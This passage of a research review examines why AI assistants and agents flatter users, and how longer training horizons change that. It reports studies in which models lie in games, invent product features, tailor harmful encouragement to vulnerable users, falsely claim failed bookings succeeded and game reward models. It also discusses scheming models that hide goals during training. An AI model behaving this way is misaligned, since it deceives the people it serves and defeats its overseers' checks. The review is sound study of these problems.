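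Judging by their private plans, the agents told many of their lies deliberately. Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken promises appeared in the plan, which named one action to announce and another to take. The exception was GPT in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% did. A written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action, but these plans show that the models could describe a deception before carrying it out.

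Some broken promises were not selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama agents broke their word 98% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points a round, close to the 3 points each agent gets when all five order the cheap dish. GPT agents broke their word almost as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points a round.

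Less lying did not always mean more goodwill. When the researchers mixed Claude and GPT agents at the restaurant, nearly all of them at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they had dropped this promise, which nobody believed, and all announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, even though they were still raising the bill and earned no more than before.

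Llama agents seemed to take announcements at face value, which lowered their scores. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points a round at the restaurant, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, so the GPT agents did not need to build trust before exploiting it.

These results show that models react to earlier rounds, but they are weak evidence that models look ahead. An agent that promises the cheap dish, sees that everyone lied and changes its announcement may be learning from experience without thinking about future rounds. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to vary whether the game was going to continue. The prompts also told every agent to "maximize your outcome", so, as in the Confidence Game, the goal came from the experimenters.

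### Sellers with a reputation to lose

Two experiments with AI sellers varied the consequences of a bad reputation. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings in competition with other sellers. Under competitive pressure, the models invented features in 63 to 80% of listings, even when told to be honest. The researchers then designed a rating that fell when customers complained, and a lower rating reduced the seller's later sales. In a comparison group, the rating stayed high whatever the seller wrote.

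AI sellers invented features freely when lying had no penalty, but invented far fewer when it reduced their sales. The researchers call this self-interested honesty, because an instruction to be honest could not explain the difference between the groups. The change depended on a short note that appeared only after a seller's rating fell. It reminded the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have harmed them. Explaining the rating rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

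These sellers protected their income in some sense, but only for a while, and only after a loss and a reminder. A far-sighted seller would have understood the rule without losing sales first.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put GPT-5.1 agents in a situation much like that of the motorists and the mechanic. Four buyers each had a big or a small problem, and only the four sellers could tell which. Depending on the rules, a seller could provide a cheap treatment that would not work, provide an expensive one that was unnecessary, or charge the expensive price for the cheap one. Each market ran for 16 rounds. In some markets, but not others, buyers could recognize a seller who had treated them before.

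Being recognizable made little difference. It often slightly reduced overcharging and treatments that didn't work, but it increased unnecessary treatments. Sellers kept cheating whether the researchers told them to be self-interested or gave them no objective. They mostly stopped only when told to care about buyers' outcomes.

A perfect planner might have done the same, so this doesn't establish that the sellers ignored the future. Everyone knew that the sixteenth round was the last, and the standard reasoning backwards from a known end removes any reason to protect a reputation. The buyers, which also ran on GPT-5.1, chose mainly by price and did little to punish cheats, so a seller that understood them would have seen no point in being honest. The result for sellers with no objective is still notable, since nobody had told them to put profit first.

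### Assistants that remember the user

Most people come back to chatbots, though not to play games with them, and many chatbots now keep notes on their users. An assistant that remembers the founder could use its notes to protect a long relationship, or it could just have more information about what the founder likes to hear.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done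 anything wrong.

The models answered each question under three conditions: without any context, after a student's real conversations, and with a short profile that a model had written from those conversations. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the percentage-point change associated with the conversations and with the profile.

| Model | No context | Student's conversations | Stored profile |
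|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. A model told to tailor its answer to a person may respond as if asked to be agreeable.

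The researchers also tested conversations that came from no user, which they made by joining machine-written exchanges about facts and writing tasks until they were as long as a student's history. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figure is less certain than the others because the model produced gibberish after more than half of these histories, and the researchers had to leave those out. The models cannot have been protecting a relationship with a particular user, because the text did not describe one. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

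The content of the history did matter when the students asked about politics. Two of the models explained policies on ten topics, such as taxes and immigration, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having a history made no difference to the ratings on average. It brought explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer them, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

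None of this requires a plan, since the short-sighted adviser would also use a file on the founder to work out what will please them today. A calculating adviser might use the file to work out which flaws the founder was likely to discover, but the study did not test for that. It varied what the model knew about the past and gave it no information about whether the user would return or learn the truth, which are the two things the four-cell test varies.

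Other tests support this. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs neutral questions with stored memories that contain false or extreme beliefs, and finds that models often repeat the bias even when the user applies no pressure. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three widely used memory systems and reports that they may increase sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) treats the problem as one of judgment, in which an assistant has to decide whether to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it. An assistant may fail at this because it is confused about how to use the memory, rather than because it is eager to please.

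### Warmer, but not always more compliant

Knowing more about a user can also make an assistant more willing to challenge them. For *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented descriptions of users, covering traits such as age, education and personality. An AI judge compared replies written with and without a description. If the description had no effect, each version would win half the comparisons.

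On personal advice, the personalized reply was more validating in 66% of comparisons and more deferential in 70%, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27%. The models used what they knew about people to sympathetically question how they saw their situation. In debates, by contrast, personalized replies were more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

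The human-like adviser might behave like this, gentle with a client but still willing to disagree. A model trained on many examples of counsellors and debating partners might also do so, by copying whichever role fits. Kelley and Riedl favour the second kind of explanation, in which personal details strengthen the role that the conversation suggests.

They also found that neutral text had no effect in debates, which seems to conflict with the results from artificial histories. But they tested this on only one model, Qwen3 235B, with a different task and measure. Jain's artificial histories were also as long as two weeks of conversation. A short irrelevant passage may have no effect even if tens of thousands of irrelevant words may make some models more agreeable.

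In another experiment, Qwen3 argued against a second copy of itself for ten rounds. It abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on, and also when its opponent built arguments from invented personal experience. Telling it about the opponent's personality did not significantly raise the rate. When the model had to defend a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference, such as an extreme workout, it sided with the preference more often the longer the user pushed.

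An adviser who wanted the user's respect next year would have a reason to stick to the goal, since the user may later regret the injury and remember who encouraged the workout. The model instead moved toward whatever would end the present argument. Short-sighted flattery would look like this, but the prompt had invited the model to reconsider its position, and it may just have found the arguments persuasive.

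### Ten turns of pressure

More recent models also give in to users during a conversation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another model played the user and adapted to the assistant's replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating experimental data.

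The benchmark scores flattery separately from warmth. An assistant can fail on flattery by giving in to a false claim or offering undeserved praise, and on warmth by ignoring or distorting what the user has said about their feelings. Without special instructions, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 conversations designed to test for it, with GPT-6-Astra at 27%. The most common fault was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted, which happened in a third of conversations on average.

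These rates don't estimate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The researchers built two versions of every scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed either one, kept a version it had failed. The simulated users also apply more pressure than most real ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply. This is not strong evidence of a steep rise in flattery, because an even spread across the five replies would already put 80% after the first, and an assistant can't abandon a position before it has taken one. However, tests of a single reply miss most of these failures.

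Prompting the models to put accuracy first sharply cut sycophancy in all eight models. Gemini's failure rate fell from 64% to 7% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27% to 3%, so the models must have been able to recognize most of the claims they had previously let pass. But they also became colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 42% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%.

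A third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 25%, and it hardly ever failed on warmth. The researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The result still suggests that much of the flattery is a default manner that a few paragraphs of instruction can change, rather than something the models pursue against their instructions. But a model that wanted approval might also obey such a prompt if it took the prompt as a sign of what would win approval.

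The timing of the failures is more informative about long-term aims. If an assistant corrects the founder in its second reply and gives in by the fourth without hearing any new evidence, the founder can see the inconsistency in the conversation. An assistant trying to build a reputation for sound judgment would do better to hold its position or agree from the start. Giving in halfway relieves immediate pressure but damages the assistant's credibility later, unless the founder is too pleased with the agreement to notice the reversal.

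## Scoring whole conversations and later outcomes

When training scores each reply separately, an assistant loses nothing by correcting the founder in one reply and backing down two replies later. Developers can change that by lengthening the training horizon, the period that the feedback covers. They could add up a person's approval over a whole conversation, ask for a judgment after the person has seen the consequences, or reward the model whenever the person comes back. These methods have very different effects on flattery.

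### Three longer objectives

If a conversation has T replies, adding up approval means maximizing

J<sub>sum</sub> = r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>

where r<sub>t</sub> is the person's approval of reply t at the time. Suppose each flattering reply earns the adviser 10 points and each candid one 7, as the meetings did in the earlier example. Over five replies, flattery earns 50 and candour 35. The founder can't launch a company in the middle of a conversation, so no bad news arrives to lower the later ratings. Adding up the ratings has turned a gap of 3 points into one of 15, and averaging them would bring it back to 3.

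Adding up the scores for each reply favours candour only if candour raises later scores enough before the conversation ends. Suppose the founder gives a hard question 4 points but enjoys the useful discussion that follows and gives each later reply 9. Praise gets 10 points at first, then 7 for each later reply because it becomes repetitive. Over five replies, candour totals 40 points and flattery 38. A reward for the first reply alone would favour praise by 6 points.

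The second objective replaces all these ratings with a single later one:

J<sub>later</sub> = R(the conversation, what the person did, what happened next)

Suppose the founder rates the adviser after the launch, and p is the chance that the founder has by then traced the losses to the adviser's silence. Flattery scores an average of 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p and candour scores 7, so candour scores higher if p is above 0.375. For the missing customers, p might be 0.9, which would give flattery 2.8. For the mediocre supplier deal, p is 0 because the founder never sees a better one, so flattery scores 10. Later ratings therefore teach a model to be candid about flaws that come to light and to keep flattering about those that don't, which is how the calculating adviser behaves.

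The third objective counts visits:

J<sub>return</sub> = P(back in month 1) + P(back in month 2) + …

The founder's opinion now matters only if it affects whether they return. If a flattered founder comes back each month with probability 0.95 and a candidly advised one with probability 0.90, they make 19 and 9 further visits on average. Even if some flattered founders see through the flattery and leave for good, flattery still produces more visits unless this happens to more than about 5% of them each month. This objective can also penalize good advice. A founder who finds customers may run out of questions, while one whose company is in trouble may come every week.

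### Advice judged after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the second objective on shopping advice. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) They argue that immediate ratings fail because a customer who hasn't yet used the advice has to predict how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

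immediate: Σ b(s) U(s)

later: Σ P(s) U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is its value to the customer. The customer's own beliefs after the conversation are b(s), while P(s) comes from a simulation that has not read the conversation. Suppose a launch is worth 1 if the company succeeds and −1 if it fails. The real chance of success is 20%, but praise has convinced the founder that it is 90%. The immediate rating is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the later one is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Praise can raise b but has no effect on P.

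In the experiment, a chatbot in an online shop had information about the features of three products that the customer lacked. The customer might need, for example, the cheapest television with 8K resolution. After questioning the chatbot, the customer bought one of the products or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when a $1,438 television would have met the need scored 0.77.

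A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It compared the chatbots of two shops and chose the service it preferred, either right after the conversations or after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train small models with either DPO or PPO, a standard algorithm for training against a reward model. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and real benefit each scored from −1 to 1.

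| Training method | When customers judged | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while real benefit fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training on judgments made after the outcome raised the average benefit above zero, even when the researchers simulated the outcomes with the small chatbot model itself (0.12 with PPO). Llama-3-8B gave similar results on restaurants and online courses.

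The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the version trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained on later ratings. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and decided whether to keep it. The first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. Real benefit was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%.

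This is good evidence that people can approve of advice that harms them and change their minds once they see the result. It is weaker evidence about current assistants, because Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and both are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The setting also made later judgments unusually easy, since a buyer who was told that a television had 8K resolution could check whether it did and knew whom to blame if it didn't. The typical participant finished in about five minutes, whereas a founder who followed bad advice would have to wait months for the result and might blame the economy.

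A rating also leaves out whatever happens after it. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the period covered grows, but the error can still be large. If each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, about a quarter of the total weight lies more than twelve months ahead.

One of their failures resembles the founder's supplier deal. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on later ratings recommended the $950 one as the only suitable choice. Customers in this version learned nothing about the products they hadn't bought, so the buyer would find that the racks did adjust and be satisfied. The chatbot's training therefore gave it little reason to mention the cheaper machine. Still, it may just have made a mistake, and one example doesn't show a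 strategy.

Training on later ratings in the shop only slightly reduced sycophancy elsewhere. On a test of how far a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones.

### Four replies instead of one

In the most direct test for the first objective, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to act as a counsellor (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). Their reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. When they trained on single replies, the reward kept rising, but the quality of the counselling, which another model graded from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

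They then had the counsellor answer a simulated patient up to four times. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward for every reply. This might have helped, because a counsellor trained on single replies came to start about 60% of them with "Okay", and a reward model given several such replies in a row might score them lower. But as before, quality improved for a while and then declined as the reward continued to rise.

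This is unsurprising, because if unearned praise adds 0.5 to the score of every reply, it also adds 0.5 to the average. Each score still reflects how good a reply looks at that moment, not how the patient is doing a month later. Sharing one reward among all the replies can also make it harder for the model to learn which ones helped, because a flattering reply gets credit for a helpful one that follows it.

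The researchers had another language model look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and it listed 13 for the four-reply version. They included calling a patient's idea "clever" or "perfect" when the patient had only agreed to something minor, and exaggerating how insightful a remark was. Others, such as asking several questions at once, had little to do with flattery. The list doesn't show how common each habit was.

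Detecting the listed habits as they appeared and subtracting a penalty for each kept quality high in both versions, including the one that scored single replies. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the single-reply habits did not keep quality high, because the counsellor found mostly different ways to raise its score.

The conversations were only four replies long, so the reward could not reflect a patient who would tire of the praise by the tenth. Still, the experiment gave no sign that scoring whole conversations makes a model protect its reputation. The model learned largely the same tricks as it had when scored on single replies.

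### When a model plays the user

Both experiments trained models on simulated people. Training with real customers and patients is slow and expensive, and it would be wrong to let a chatbot mislead thousands of them just to find out what they thought afterwards. But a model trained this way learns to please simulated people, who may differ from real ones.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama, two of them fine-tuned on the earlier ratings, without knowing which was which. In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o played each participant, using a profile of that person's background, values and wishes for AI.

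The real participants rewarded sycophancy even when rating whole conversations. Fine-tuning raised a model's sycophancy by 0.50 on a ten-point scale, and each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after the researchers controlled for length and other traits. By this rough measure, sycophancy accounts for about 1 point of the fine-tuned models' 4-to-6-point lead over the original Llama, and more specific answers account for about 2.

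The simulated users behaved quite differently from real people in conversation. The researchers scored users' messages for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement and requests for validation. Real people averaged 1.18 out of 10, while GPT-4o's imitations averaged 3.41. The assistants were also 0.41 points more sycophantic with the imitations.

Sycophancy also developed differently in the two kinds of conversation. With real people, sycophancy on one side predicted more of it on the other side in the next turn. When a person's message was one point more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic. When a simulated user's message was more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply was slightly less so. This difference matters more for training on whole conversations than on single replies, because a reward over several turns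 depends on how the user responds. A model trained with such simulators would get little exposure to the mutual flattery that builds up with real people, and too much to users who accept whatever it tells them.

The simulators' rankings of the conversations favoured sycophantic assistants about as much as people's did, and on average they put the four models in the right order. But they identified an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulator like this could show that customers in general dislike being misled, but it would be a poor guide to what a particular founder will regret.

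Simpler decisions are easier to imitate. In all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, their simulated customer agreed with the majority of 30 people about which shop was better. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators, trained on real behaviour, are considerably more advanced. Kirk and colleagues did not train an assistant on the simulated conversations, so the effects on training are inferred from how those conversations went.

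### Changing the person who judges

A longer period of feedback also gives a system more opportunity to change the person who provides it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when a system gains by doing so. In their model, a person's judgments depend on a mental state θ, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the system's actions can alter that state. Adding up approval then means maximizing

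Σ R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>)

where a<sub>t</sub> is the system's action, s<sub>t</sub> and s<sub>t+1</sub> are the situations before and after it, and θ<sub>t</sub> is the person's state of mind at that step.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one gives a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each theory after that gives 100. The total over T steps is 100(T − 2), so converting him is the best policy for any period longer than two steps, though a system that counted only the first step would not show him the first theory.

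The researchers could avoid this by letting Bob's original self judge every step. But if Bob already believed conspiracy theories when training started, the system would keep supplying them and have no reason to help him reconsider. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count, and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. They also show that, under fairly weak conditions, adding up approval over a long enough period gives the system a reason to influence people. Shortening the period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For instance, an adviser judged only on today's meeting gains from praise that will mislead the founder for months.

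Waiting for a later judgment doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than reminding her of her plans. She ends up content with fast food and approves of what the assistant did. Liang and colleagues' method would not prevent this because it treats people's preferences as fixed. It only stops a chatbot from gaining by distorting what they expect.

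Some influence is welcome. A founder who learns from an adviser to ask about customers first has changed too, and will probably be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so we can't distinguish a good teacher from a manipulator by the mathematics alone.

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks,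 and far more users went ahead. This is a small example of the incentive in Carroll's theory, because the model's reward in the second turn depended on how its first reply had changed the user's behaviour.

In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. Asking users for their judgment later would expose the false claim, because they would discover at the airport that they had no booking. It would probably not expose the second tactic, because users who stayed at home would never find out that the tool had failed.

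The researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to give it even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognize those users from background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This can happen because training shifts the odds of flattery separately for different prompts. If the model can tell the groups apart, good feedback from the other 98% doesn't stop it from flattering the 2%. An evaluator who picked conversations at random would find this behaviour in only about one in fifty.

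Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. When the researchers let the model reason on a private scratchpad, some of its notes looked like strategic manipulation, but mostly it justified whatever training had rewarded. This suggests the model more likely learned what works and explained it afterwards than planned how to exploit people, though such notes may not show why it acted as it did.

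The experiment shows what training on bad feedback can do, but not how much bad feedback real users give. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the one about harmful actions unrealistic. OpenAI did use the same kind of signal five months later in its GPT-4o update, but that episode doesn't show whether a commercial model would single out vulnerable users.

### Asking again after days or weeks

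Developers could ask real users to rate a conversation again later instead of simulating its outcome. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this. When someone talked to a chatbot about a topic likely to lead to action, such as shopping or travel, the extension asked for a rating. It asked again when a related email suggested that the person had followed up. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

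Trust fell in 32 of the 71 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, until a colleague explained that it was no longer in force. This matches the shopping study, in which immediate ratings were too generous, but the evidence is weak. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five measures. More than two-thirds of the conversations the extension recorded were about homework. One participant said that the repeated questions had made them notice how affirming the chatbot was, so asking twice may itself have reduced trust.

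*Position* proposes a larger version, in which users could agree to answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate models and then, if the measures proved sound, to train them. The paper describes three possible training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first would score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. The second would use another model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The third would wait for the outcomes and favour conversations that led to less regret.

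Predicting the outcome after each reply could show which reply made the difference. If the predicted chance of regret falls from 60% to 45% after the adviser mentions the missing customers, that reply immediately receives a reward of 0.15. When the real outcome arrives, a final adjustment corrects any error in the predictions, so the total reward still depends only on what happened. But if developers save time by leaving out this correction, the prediction becomes another reward model for the assistant to exploit. Even with the real outcome, developers would have to separate the effect of one conversation from the effects of six months of other advice, the founder's own decisions and luck.

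The paper accepts that follow-ups could be noisy, biased and intrusive, but argues that developers already rely on substitutes such as engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. Some critics fear that assistants would impose their own idea of a good life. The paper responds that users should choose whether an assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and should be free to overrule it. This would help a founder who knows they need to be challenged, but someone who wants praise may never choose an assistant that challenges them.

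Commercial pressure favours the third objective. *Position* points out that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the assistant less. Williams and colleagues add that user ratings cost a company nothing to collect. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but a company could measure that by adding up ratings, asking people later or counting their visits.

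These measures can disagree. Kirk and colleagues found that the model a participant wrote to first, or most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30 to 39% of cases. If a company judged satisfaction by return visits, its successes could also include the people in the four-week experiment who wanted their assistant more while liking it less.

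## Long agentic tasks and goals that outlast them

Developers also train language models as agents, which use tools and may work for hours before delivering a result. Suppose the founder asks an agent to find out whether anyone wants the product. The agent chooses people to interview, writes the questions, analyses the answers and delivers a report after 300 actions. If the developers score only the report, the whole job is one episode, and the first action can affect a reward that arrives hours later.

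### How a final score reaches the first step

Training has to work out which of the 300 actions helped, a problem called credit assignment. The usual solution is crude. Redwood Research notes that developers of language models normally give a single reward at the end of an episode. If that reward is R and the last step is T, the return for an action at step t is

G<sub>t</sub> = γ<sup>T−t</sup> R

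The first action would get only about 5% of R with γ at 0.99, but every action gets all of R with γ at 1. A simple algorithm then changes the probability of each action in proportion to R − b, where b is the average score of several attempts at the same task.

When an attempt scores above average, training makes all its actions more likely, including the useless ones. But useless actions turn up about as often in below-average attempts, so their gains and losses roughly cancel over many attempts. Actions that raise the score become steadily more common.

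Suppose the agent interviews the founder's friends in half its attempts and strangers in the other half. Friends are enthusiastic, so reports based on their interviews please the grader and average 8 points, while the others average 6. With b at 7, interviewing friends gets an average push of +1 and interviewing strangers gets −1. Training therefore reinforces interviewing friends even if the grader doesn't approve of that choice or notice it.

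Training of this kind can also reward reputation management within a task. If the grader reads progress updates, it may more readily believe an agent's evening summary when the agent admitted a small mistake that morning. If the admission raises the final score, training reinforces it. Sobel's false friend earns trust in the same way. Training on single replies to a fixed set of prompts couldn't teach this, because no later reply would benefit from the trust.

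### Tests and readers

How much flattery an AI learns from a long task depends on how the task is scored. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose the program passes eight of ten tests. Flattery can't change that number, but the reward model might give the agent 2 points if it reports the two failures and 3 if it says everything important works, so the rosier report earns 11 points in total instead of 10.

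An agent can still cheat on tests, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, which is dishonest but isn't flattery. If tests alone decide the score, candid and rosy reports earn the same reward, and the earlier formula implies that the share of rosy reports does not change. In practice the share may shift, because the same network produces both the code and the report. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) points out that selection on one behaviour can change others for this reason.

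A reader is also easier to mislead about a long task than a short one, because someone who spends five minutes reading a report on eight hours of work has to take most of it on trust. Farquhar and colleagues add that longer tasks give an agent more chances to tamper with the tools people use to check it. Replacing single replies with day-long projects could therefore increase flattery if people or reward models grade the reports, but have little effect if programs do all the grading.

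### Whether a goal stops when the score arrives

An agent that thinks ahead will do better on a day-long task, so training on long tasks plausibly favours planning and concern for later results. But the task is scored at a definite time, so if a founder relies on the agent's rosy report and regrets it after that, the regret has no effect on training.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applies this reasoning to month-long episodes. Training on these episodes pushes a model directly to care about the coming month, but not anything later, and penalizes it if it gives up reward within the month for a later benefit. An agent that came to want esteem beyond the end of its tasks would therefore have learned a broader goal than training required.

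Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model's goals might outlast its task. Goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care in the sixth minute whether the problem gets solved. Similarly, a wish for the founder to think well of one's work doesn't naturally end when the work is scored. Models may also measure time in words or clicks instead of days, so a time limit they learned in training might not match the calendar. And an agent trained on month-long tasks gets used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, which would make a long-term goal easier to acquire. Carlsmith thinks long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, though he calls part of his reasoning a "very hazy" intuition.

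Pursuing goals in the distant future takes effort away from the task. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a problem, but uses them to write an appeal to the world to solve it within a century, and gets a poor score. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering a model more of what it wants later in exchange for less now, then training it not to accept. This works only until the model understands its situation, because it can then refuse the offer in order to protect its goal.

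Training may work against an agent that wants lasting esteem. Suppose the agent finds a flaw in a founder's business plan that will surface later, and mentioning it now would lower the agent's score. Training then discourages the candour that would have earned the founder's respect. If the flaw will never surface, an agent that wants lasting esteem and one that wants a good score will both keep quiet, so training puts no pressure on either to change. A grader who rewards bad news would encourage candour instead, but only about flaws the grader can recognize as real.

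Developers could wait for the founder's later judgment, as in the shopping experiment. But Carlsmith warns that editing the reward for an earlier episode could extend the period a model's goals cover. The model might develop the goal of keeping the stored reward from ever being lowered, which would give it a lasting reason to control whoever can change it.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers models whose goal is reward for its own sake. It estimates a 55% chance that such a model's goal is limited to reward in the current episode and a 45% chance that it extends further, for example to reward for every copy of the model. The 45% includes a 20% chance that the model acts openly on the wider goal and a 25% chance that it hides the goal during training so that training won't remove it.

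Much of the argument depends on whether episodes interact. Most current training keeps them separate, so a model whose goal extends beyond one episode loses almost no reward because of it. That would change if many copies worked on shared code and each received a reward for its own part, because a copy that neglected its part to help another would score lower. A model can also lose reward this way when developers reward it for confessing to cheating in an earlier task. If it wanted to protect future rewards, it might keep quiet so that developers wouldn't close the loophole, and would lose the reward for confessing.

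The percentages are estimates from one essay about near-future models, not measurements. Wanting reward also differs from wanting esteem, though the two are hard for an observer to tell apart when people's opinions determine the reward.

### Selection after the episode

A model is shaped both by training on episodes and by developers' choices when they compare finished models, release some and abandon others. These choices can depend on effects that no single episode included. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed with very simple learners how much such an outer loop of selection can matter.

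In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or cheat it. The reward depends on the present choice and the previous one:

| | Cheats now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In the experiments mentioned earlier, cheating always gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step. A basic algorithm with a discount factor of 0 took the immediate gain, but Q-learning sometimes didn't.

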